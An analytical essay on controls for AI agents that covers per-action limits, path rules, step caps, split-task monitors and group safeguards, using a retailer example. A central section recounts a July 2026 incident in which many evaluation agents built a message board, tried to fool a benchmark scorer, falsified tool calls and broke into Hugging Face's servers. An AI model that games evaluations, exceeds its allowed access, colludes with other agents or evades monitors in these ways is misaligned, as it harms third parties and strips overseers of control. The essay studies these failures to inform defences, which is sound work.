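Some checks need judgement, such as whether shop 17 needs more paper bags, and the retailer might use a second language model for them. If that model's developer updates it, it might reject an order it would previously have approved. It may also become less reliable when the retailer replaces the purchasing model, because the retailer tested it on the old model's orders and explanations. If the checking model and the purchasing agent read the same misleading email, it may fool them both.

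The retailer can reduce the damage by letting the second model block an order or send it to a person, but never approve one above $500. If the second model is misled or outdated, it could then miss a bad order below that limit, but it couldn't raise the limit. The retailer could also keep a set of past orders, including some known bad ones, and run them through the second model whenever either model changes.

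## Whether harm shows in a single step or a single model

The retailer's $500 limit still works if the model changes, but it applies to each order separately. Some harms appear only when someone combines several harmless-looking parts, such as one agent's steps or answers from different models.

### Splitting a purchase

Suppose a dishonest supplier persuades shop 17's agent to buy $1,920 of goods the shop doesn't need. A single order for that amount would need a person's approval, but four orders of $480 would not. The retailer could also require approval for any order that takes the shop's spending with one supplier above $1,000 in a day.

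| Order | Amount | Total if every order goes through | $500 limit on each order | $1,000 running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $480 | $480 | Passes | Passes |
| Second | $480 | $960 | Passes | Passes |
| Third | $480 | $1,440 | Passes | Goes to a person |
| Fourth | $480 | $1,920 | Passes | Goes to a person |

The retailer still loses $960 on the first two orders. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can also spend the full $1,920 over two days. A weekly limit of $1,000 would prevent that, but a shop that normally spends $400 a day with one supplier would reach it on the third day. The dishonest supplier might also trade under four company names and take one order under each. The retailer would then need a limit on the shop's total spending across all suppliers, like the budget limit in Google's payment protocol.

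Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together the transactions they know one person made in a day. Breaking up a deposit to avoid the report, which is called structuring, is a crime even if the money is legitimate. Someone who deposits $9,000 on two consecutive days may be structuring or may just own a restaurant that takes in that much cash each day, so prosecutors have to prove what the person was trying to do.

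A running total needs no such proof, so it suits AI agents well. Shop 17's agent might split an order because a misleading email told it to, because its last large order got stuck waiting for approval, or because the goods come in four boxes. The retailer may never find out which, but it can hold the third order in every case, because having a person review an order is much less serious than sending someone to prison.

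### Rules on the execution path

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be allowed, but together they could leak confidential data. They suggest judging each proposed step in light of what the agent has already done.

They define a policy as a function that returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the proposed step would break the policy. It has four inputs:

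| Input | What it contains | Example for shop 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Registered facts about the agent | It buys supplies, and the retailer owns it |
| Path so far | The steps it has taken on this task | It has opened a file of staff salaries |
| Proposed action | The type of action and its content | Send an email to a supplier |
| Shared state | Facts recorded across all the company's agents | Other shops' orders from that supplier today |

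Control software evaluates the policy before the step happens, so it can still block the email. For most policies, it doesn't have to reread thousands of earlier steps each time, because it can keep a few facts up to date, such as the number of steps taken, the most sensitive data opened and whether a person has given approval.

The running total fits this scheme. If the agent places all four $480 orders during one task, the earlier orders are on its path. If it treats each order as a new task, each one starts a new path, so the retailer has to keep the total in the shared state. Shared state also allows rules on information that passes between agents.

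A list of permitted tools is a special case of the policy function. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if the tool is on the list and 1 if it isn't. An agent with permission to send email can therefore send it before or after opening the salary file. A path rule can allow email before the agent opens the file and block it afterwards.

When several policies apply to one step, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into a single score:

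v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here each p is the probability from one policy, and v is the probability that the step breaks at least one of them. Suppose shop 17's agent wants to email a supplier. One policy gives a score that rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at step 200. The agent has taken 40 steps, so the score is 0.2. Another policy rates the most sensitive data the agent has opened on a scale of 0 to 4. The agent has opened a level 2 file, which gives 0.5. The combined score is:

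v = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

If the retailer has a person review every step that scores above 0.55, neither policy alone would trigger a review, but the two together would.

Multiplying the terms assumes that the two violations are independent, meaning that a step that breaks one policy is no more or less likely to break the other. Kaptein and colleagues don't state this assumption. The correct answer would be 0.5 if every step that broke the first policy also broke the second, and 0.7 if no step broke both. The error can be much larger with more policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, but if all ten scores depend on the same fact, the true probability could be as low as 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block.

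The formula also works only if the scores are real probabilities, meaning that about one in five steps scoring 0.2 should turn out to be violations. Nobody has enough data to check this yet, and the control software sold by Kaptein and colleagues' own company, Kyvvu, treats the scores as severity ratings. The paper reports no experiments, so it is also unclear how much harm path rules would prevent or how many useful tasks they would stop. For now, the retailer would probably do better with simple yes-or-no rules, such as requiring approval for any outside email after an agent has opened salary data. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to take this form.

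Their measure of a company's total risk is also flawed, because it adds up only the score of each task's last step and keeps the sum within a budget. Suppose a reviewer lets the email through at 0.6 and the agent then finishes by saving a note. The data policy returns 0 for the note because nothing leaves the company, so the task ends with a score of about 0.2, which comes only from the step count. Using the highest score from any step in the task would avoid this.

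A path rule catches only combinations that somebody anticipated. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. They suggest simulating what the agent might do next before allowing a step, but leave open whether this can be made reliable.

### Capping the number of steps

Limiting how long an agent can work alone doesn't require anyone to predict which combination of actions will be harmful. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes such a limit, mainly to prevent catastrophes as serious as human extinction. An agent could take up to T consecutive actions without a person only after there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. After T actions, it would have to stop or continue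 under close human supervision.

Osogami's reason for counting actions is that they are easy to observe. A regulator can't list every state of the world that might lead to a catastrophe, and the computation used in training says little about an agent that does most of its reasoning afterwards. The count could leave out internal reasoning and include only steps that affect something outside the agent. Developers or deployers would give a regulator three things:

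- a list of the actions the agent may take by itself
- the proposed limit and how they count towards it
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. Osogami suggests the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for companies that break the rules. A faulty agent could miscount, so a count kept by the retailer's payment system would be more reliable.

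The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that no single action is catastrophic under normal conditions, so an agent must not have access to something like a nuclear launch. The second is that adding one more action to a sequence already known to be safe adds only a little risk. The second assumption can fail with just two actions. Reading the salary file and emailing a supplier are each harmless alone, but emailing the supplier after reading the file can leak all of it. Evidence about single actions would not have revealed this danger.

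The evidence is also hard to collect because the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly with their length. An agent with 10 possible actions has 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. A developer can test only a sample, which is most likely to miss the rare disasters that worry Osogami.

A low cap would need a lot of human attention. With a cap of three orders, shop 17's agent would have to stop eight times a day while placing its usual 25 orders, and the retailer's 40 agents would stop 320 times. The cap would let three of the four $480 orders through, one more than the running total does. A reviewer who looked only at the fourth order might approve it too, so the reviewer needs to see the whole series.

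Osogami proposes raising the cap slowly to slow the growth of agents' autonomy. But if regulators required one week of evidence for each extra action, the cap would take about 19 years to reach 1,000. Some agents already take thousands of steps on a task, though not all of those steps would count toward the cap. Regulators could raise the cap by more each time, but the newly allowed sequences would then be less like the ones already shown to be safe.

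Kaptein and colleagues' step-count policy also limits how long an agent can run. For an ordinary business, a fixed limit is a cheap way to stop an agent that has got stuck or strayed far from its task. Osogami's stricter version makes more sense for agents with access to systems such as power grids, where a company can justify paying people to check the work often.

### Combining models

Tests of a single model can miss harm that comes from using several models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could complete harmful tasks with two models much more often than with either model alone. A strong model with good safeguards may help with the difficult parts of a task if those parts look harmless, while a weaker model without such safeguards does the rest. The strong model may never produce anything malicious.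 They conclude that safety testing should cover more than one model at a time.

This is a serious problem for controls that rely on a decision before release. A developer can show that its model refuses every dangerous request and still not know what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, since 20 models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A developer could instead test its new model alongside the strongest open-weight model, with that model's refusals removed. This would be a reasonable worst case, but it could miss a weaker model with an unusual specialist skill, and the result would go out of date whenever a better open-weight model came out.

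### Detecting split tasks

Companies that host models can also look for split tasks while the models are in use. They have a practical reason to, because attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign against 30 targets divided their work into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work and gave them to Claude Code. Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

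Checking one request at a time works badly when a harmful task is split across several requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often detectors gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, scored only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76.

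The same study then tested a system that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. This helped a large model much more than a small one, whose score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a different kind of record, which tracks the components of harmful projects that a user obtains across sessions. Experts first list each project's components, such as a scam website and the email that leads people to it. After each session, a language model ticks off any components the user has obtained. The system flags the user once a large enough share of any list is ticked off. It ignores users' stated purposes, because anyone can invent a harmless reason. However, it can't recognise a project that no expert has listed, and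 the study covered only two kinds of harm.

Someone with several accounts could avoid this kind of record, so Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking campaigns spread over many accounts at one provider. Their monitor groups similar requests from different users and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model examine the whole group. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

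All three studies found that a longer memory helped:

| Study | What the record joins | Measure | One request or session at a time | With the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | One user's requests (larger model) | Detector score | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Isak and Dressman, 2026 | One user's sessions | Harmful cases caught | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Similar requests from many accounts | Campaigns caught | 55% | 65.8% |

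The last row comes from a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Both monitors wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations, which would be about 400 out of 27,200. With only 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, with a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. Its advantage over an ordinary monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a major provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The study counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have finished part of the work before the refusal.

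### When to stop a task

A monitor that recognises a split task may still act too early or too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated records of agents at work. They defined a window for a timely warning, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would come before there was good reason for it, and one at message 71 would be too late.

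Most of the set-ups caught 78% to 96% of split tasks, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless ones. But their first warning came inside the window in only 14% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the others came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm.

An early warning still stops a harmful task, so these results are less bad for prevention than they look. But some monitors seem to react to how a conversation sounds rather than to what the agent does. When Pramod and colleagues changed the records so that the agent refused to do anything harmful, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the altered records with most of the models tested. A company that relied on such a monitor would interrupt many conversations that the agent was already handling properly.

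The study also had a monitor read the whole conversation and judge either the intent behind the tasks or the agent's current action. When it judged intent, it scored 0.960 on split tasks but 0.521, little better than guessing, on attacks hidden in emails and other material that the agent read. When it judged the action, it scored 0.952 on split tasks and 0.985 on hidden attacks. The action therefore seems to be the right thing to judge, as long as the monitor can see what came before it. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so the exact scores may not hold for real traffic.

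### The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for combined harm

The definition of catastrophic risk in the July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Other software presumably includes other AI models. The bill's definitions don't explain what makes a contribution material.

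Some exclusion of this kind is reasonable. Without it, a developer might be held responsible for an attack because the attacker had used its model to format a spreadsheet. The exclusion is harder to apply in the case Jones and colleagues describe, where a frontier model solves the hard part of a problem from prompts that don't reveal the harmful purpose. Its developer could argue that the model gave only ordinary engineering help, and a regulator could reply that the attack would have failed without that help. A contribution can be material without being malicious, so the regulator's reading seems closer to the bill's wording.

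Brown and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure this with "misuse uplift", which they define as the success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate alone. If a weak model completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks and the two models together complete 45%, the uplift is 40 percentage points, and it would be hard to call the strong model's contribution immaterial. If together they complete only 6%, the developer has a good case for the exclusion. The Under Secretary who would write the bill's detailed rules could require this comparison in developers' risk assessments.

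Two other parts of the definition may leave out harm that is split into parts. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". If agents stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but a court might count the thefts as 600 incidents. The bill also excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form. Each answer a user collects might be in a textbook, even if the hard part was knowing which answers to collect and how to fit them together.

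### Work divided between providers

Path rules and step caps only work if someone can see all the steps. An honest deployer can usually arrange this. If the retailer's agents use models from three companies, the retailer can still send every tool call through its own control software, which can record the full path and count the actions without the companies having to share anything.

A fraudster won't run that software, and could divide a 12-step job equally among agents at three providers that each allow five steps without supervision. Each agent would take four steps, so none would reach the cap. A path rule at any one provider would also cover only four steps, which may not include the harmful combination.

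Neither proposal fully solves this. Kaptein and colleagues designed their shared state for a single organisation and leave open how several organisations would handle trust, liability and the exchange of information. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, which requires a central controller or agents that report their actions to one another. Osogami acknowledges that the proposal has no solution for agents that contribute to the same result by chance, and that malicious users could find ways around the cap.

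The detection studies also don't cover jobs split between providers. Isak and Dressman follow one user ID and leave tasks spread over several accounts or different companies' models to future work. The monitor for campaigns spread over many accounts works within one provider. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI companies could make extra accounts harder to open by checking identity or payment details, perhaps with help from existing rules that require banks to know their customers. This would help a provider link several accounts to one person, but if that person split a job between two providers, each could know the person's name and still see only part of the job.

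Someone would have to combine the records. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies share information about threats. The federal government's AI Action Plan also calls for an information-sharing centre, but for critical infrastructure companies that use AI rather than for frontier developers.

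A centre for developers would be most useful after one of them had recognised an attack and could tell the others what to look for. It would help less with a new task whose parts all looked innocent, because no provider would have a reason to report its part. To find such a task, the centre would need records of a great many ordinary conversations, which would seriously reduce privacy. It might instead collect only moderately suspicious requests, linked to a customer by a code that hides their name. It would then miss parts that raised no suspicion and any work done with a downloaded model.

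## Whether harm shows in a single agent

When several agents work together, they can cause harm that nobody planned. Each agent may have a valid ID, a real principal and permission for everything it does, and the harm comes from what passes between them. By contrast, someone who divides a harmful job between two AI providers has a plan that investigators might uncover.

### An information barrier between agents

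Some banks advise companies on takeovers and also trade shares. Traders could profit unfairly from knowing about a takeover in advance, so these banks put an information barrier between the two businesses. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank with an AI agent on each side. The advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then hands a task to the trading agent. When the trading agent replies with information related to the deal, the advisory agent holds material from both sides of the barrier, though neither agent has broken a rule on its own.

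To prevent this, control software could keep a ledger for all the bank's agents:

1. The advisory agent opens the deal file, and the software labels the agent in the ledger as holding advisory information.
2. The agent asks the trading agent to summarise recent trading in the company's shares.
3. The software sees that the request would cross the barrier and blocks it before the trading agent receives it.

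Checking only the advisory agent would show a permitted file and a permitted request, and checking only the trading agent would show an ordinary question from another of the bank's agents.

The ledger depends on good labels. If nobody has labelled a memo about the deal, an agent can read it and still talk to the other side. Information can also travel through a third agent, such as one that schedules meetings for both businesses. The software could pass the advisory label to every agent that reads the advisory agent's output, but after a few weeks most of the bank's agents might carry both labels and be unable to work with anyone. The bank could avoid some of this by using a new scheduling agent, with no memory, for each task.

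### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had improvised in an internal system, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

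Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But some had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automated scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of the board's activity went into trying to fool that scorer.

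The attack on Hugging Face seems to have grown out of this effort. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. It counted 97 that wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 that wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

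The agents divided up the work. One sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

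OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June but that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents using a board and let the evaluation continue |
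| 5–6 July | OpenAI responds to an outage and clears the board as a side effect |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests start another board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity and connects it to the attack |

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some internal data and passwords for Hugging Face's production systems.

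Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When an alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

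The incident also led to a bill in Congress by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Loss of control over a model would be one possible trigger. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face shut them out, so an order to stop the attack would probably have come too late.

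### What other controls might have caught

None of the controls considered here applied to the agents in July, so what each control would have done is an inference from the published accounts.

A release licence would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol might well have passed a licensing review and still joined the attack. A reviewer would have judged it with its public safeguards on, but OpenAI had switched some of them off to measure its hacking ability. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests by a factor of more than 100. A law requiring tests before internal use would have applied to the research model, but the harm happened during such a test, so the law would also have needed rules on how to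 test safely.

Individual agent IDs would have helped mainly with the investigation. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one login to an internal system, which made it harder to tell them apart. With separate IDs, staff could have seen sooner which agents were using the board and stopped them. But an ID alone would not have changed an agent's behavior. The agents even created their own form of ID to work together better. After one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

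IDs would have been less useful to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. With an ID naming OpenAI, it would have known at once. However, the agents got in with real users' logins that had leaked online, so they would have had no reason to show an ID of their own.

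Checks on outgoing actions look the most promising of the three. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they take effect. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a sample of records from the incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Blocking even some of those actions might have prevented the break-in, though the result is preliminary and comes from the company whose agents caused the harm. The reviewer would probably have missed the start of the cooperation, because leaving a short note in a shared system looks harmless.

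The reviewer would also need to see what an agent actually did. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. These were small tests, and METR saw no sign that the agents meant to deceive people rather than the scorer. Still, the falsified calls are a reason to run action checks outside the agent's machine, as KAIROS does.

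OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved that system using lessons from the incident, so the comparison favors the system. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June those who received one let the tests continue.

### Testing agents together

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They describe three ways a group can fail, which could all affect the retailer's 40 purchasing agents:

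| Failure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Several agents each order stock to cover the same shortage |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Two retailers' agents bid up the price of the last paper bags |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high |

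Making each agent loyal to its principal would not prevent conflict, because the principals may want different things. Small errors can also build up. If an agent misreads one delivery date in 100, a person can easily correct the mistake, but it can spread if 39 other agents plan around the wrong date.

The July incident suggests that a group of agents can do things its members can't do alone. METR judges that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One reason is that each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not see what the scorer did next. Some agents left behind small programs that reported back to the board. A single agent could not have learned anything this way, because no other agent would have been there to read the report.

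METR based its judgement on observation and didn't run the same agents separately for comparison. METR also says that some of the cooperation may have been a distraction, and the agents had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July. A controlled experiment would give two sets of agents the same tasks and total computing budget, and let only one set communicate. Without equal budgets, the communicating set might do better only because it used more computing power.

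Agents can also behave differently around other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it had received permission. A test of that agent alone might have recorded only the hesitation. Agents sometimes restrained each other too. For example, one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering.

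Researchers have studied group effects in pricing for longer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites economic research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by watching the market, without communicating. Testing one supplier's algorithm by itself would not reveal this, because it would have no rival to respond to. *Colosseum* (2026) covers the related problem of auditing collusion within groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate.

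A developer can't test its agents with every other agent they will meet, but it could at least test many copies of its own agent together, including on tasks that can't be solved. This would have been useful for OpenAI, whose agents mostly ran on one model.

### Controls on a whole group

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a larger version of this problem. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills rather than as the single system developers usually expect. In a simple case, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth coordinates the work. Together they produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. A much larger network might become generally capable without anyone noticing,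 because no single agent would fail a safety test.

They propose to let agents work together inside controlled markets, with rules for the whole group as well as for each member. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the same concern and describes a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form. The July incident gives some idea of how the proposed controls might perform:

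| Control | How it would work | Evidence from July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insulation | All contact with the outside world goes through monitored gateways | OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents |
| Circuit breaker | Software slows or pauses agents when their combined activity passes a threshold | Activity on the board rose sharply well before the attack |
| Shared ledger | Each entry is cryptographically tied to the one before, which exposes later changes | Some agents falsified actions as they happened, which this would not expose |
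| Deposit | An agent has to put up money, which it forfeits if it causes harm | Some agents sacrificed their own success for the group |
| Network monitoring | Software looks for tightly connected clusters of agents | A few agents coordinated much of the work |

The circuit breaker seems the most useful of these. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. The attack on Hugging Face began about two days later. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate, so even an alarm set at 100 messages probably wouldn't have gone off by mistake.

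Choosing a threshold is harder when agents are supposed to communicate. The retailer's 40 agents normally place 1,000 orders a day, and a breaker that paused them at 2,000 might stop them in the week before Christmas. Tomašev and colleagues suggest responding in stages, starting with limits on the busiest agents and pausing everything non-essential only in an emergency. They would also keep the exact triggers secret, because capable agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold. Secrecy makes sense as a guard against evasion, but a business whose agents have been stopped would need some way to find out why and appeal.

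Deposits may work less well for agents than for people. The agents in July often gave up their own task to help the others, so the threat of losing a deposit might not have changed what they did. A deposit could still make their owners more careful. Tomašev and colleagues also look to company law, under which a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee caused the harm. This would be easy to apply when one company runs all the agents, as OpenAI did, but harder when agents from 20 companies cause a loss together and nobody set them up as a group.

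Insulating agents from the outside economy severely limits what they can do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) contrasts closed markets, where agents can experiment safely, with fully open ones, where agents take part in the ordinary economy. The retailer's purchasing agents must buy real goods from real suppliers to be useful, so they can't stay in a closed market. Tomašev and colleagues would allow monitored contact with the outside and have people approve important actions, but they accept that a capable group of agents could overwhelm the reviewers.

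Their framework is a research agenda, and they say many of its measures still need to be developed. For now, companies could take simpler steps, such as counting messages between their agents and giving someone the authority to pause all the agents.

### Who could keep a shared record

The bank can keep a ledger of its own agents, and OpenAI can count messages on its own systems. But the July incident crossed company boundaries, and each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose agents had caused them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not yet know about the break-in. The agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out. If Hugging Face's evidence had reached OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests in time to prevent that.

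*AI Integrity* proposes an information-sharing centre for developers. The centre could have helped here only if companies that agents attack could use it too. Hugging Face could then have sent it the times and technical traces of the attack without knowing which developer was responsible, and every developer could have compared them with its own records.

A permanent record of contacts between different companies' agents would be a much bigger undertaking. Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory that links each agent to its legal owner, shared hubs for reports of incidents, and several independent bodies with the power to investigate. Licensed auditors and insurers could do some of the checking. This leaves open who would run the central parts, and each candidate has a drawback:

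| Possible keeper | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large AI company | Already sees many agents' requests | Would learn about its rivals' business |
| Bank or payment network | Already keeps reliable records of payments | Doesn't see messages between agents |
| Government agency | Can require companies to take part | Could use the record for surveillance |
| Independent industry body | Has no competing product to sell | Depends on members' money and cooperation |

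An independent body supervised by a regulator looks like the best compromise, but it would still have trouble blocking an agent's actions itself. Kaptein and colleagues note that a company using somebody else's agent service may receive only logs of what the agent has already done. A shared record built from such logs could help investigators but couldn't stop the actions.

Reading the record would also be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing to analyse about 1,300 transcripts over six days. It relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the agents' errors sometimes went unnoticed for a while. An organisation that collected every company's transcripts could not study all of them this closely.

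### Privacy and competition

Cost and privacy are both reasons not to collect everything. As with agent IDs, a list of the services a person's agent contacts could reveal a lot about that person, even without the messages. Hammond and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring as a subject that needs more research.

Each company could keep its full records and send the shared body only coded agent IDs, times and counts. The body could ask for the contents after an alarm, perhaps with a court's permission if they concerned a private person. That data would be enough to notice hundreds of agents suddenly contacting one another, but not to enforce the bank's information barrier, which depends on knowing what each agent has read. A bank would have to add labels for its confidential deals, and an outsider could infer from even a label that a takeover was coming. Information barriers are therefore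 better left to each bank.

The codes would offer limited protection, because someone who knew when a person had booked a flight might identify that person's agent. Changing the codes every day would make this harder, but it would also make it harder to spot cooperation that developed over weeks. An owner with many agent IDs could also make one operation look like the work of unrelated owners.

A record of purchases could also harm competition. It would show what each retailer buys, from whom and at what price. Suppliers that could see it could use it to coordinate their prices, so a record meant to detect collusion could make collusion easier. Joining might also cost a small shop as much as it costs a large chain, and Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to take account of a company's size.

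Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could also take control of the central system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that they could then disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. An organisation able to pause every agent in a market could ruin a company by pausing only its agents. Splitting the work would limit the damage. For example, one body could keep the record, and another would have to approve any pause.

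A general record of agents' activity may be unnecessary for monitoring pricing. A competition authority could collect prices directly from the suppliers, without showing them to rivals, and look for prices that stay high when costs fall. It could do this whether people or agents had set the prices.

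## How often action checks err and who can enforce them

An action check prevents harm only if it can pick out one harmful action among a great many harmless ones and whoever runs it is able and willing to refuse that action.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An action check catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day:

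- harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one alarm in 500 flags a harmful action. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. Catching every harmful action would mean catching one more every ten days, while halving the false-alarm rate would save about 2,500 reviews a day.

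The check may still be worth its cost, depending on the harm it prevents. If each review costs $2 and the reviewers make no mistakes, stopping one harmful action costs about $1,000. That is worth paying to prevent the deletion of a hospital database, but not to avoid ordering a box of the wrong paper bags.

The company could instead check only actions that are costly or hard to undo. Koch uses reversibility as one test of whether a rule belongs in an action check. Microsoft has told the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If 0.8% of the company's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, it would check 8,000 a day. If all 10 harmful actions were among them, the same check would raise 40 false alarms, and one alarm in five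 would be real.

The false-alarm rate would probably rise, though, because payments and deletions look more suspicious than ordinary steps. *StepGuard* (2026) found that 43.6% of the 307 false alarms from its model for checking tool calls were harmless uses of sensitive tools. But even if the rate rose tenfold to 5%, the company would get 400 false alarms instead of 5,000. The larger drawback of a narrow check is that it ignores harmful actions that can be undone, which the company still has to notice and undo in time.

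### When people approve each action

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

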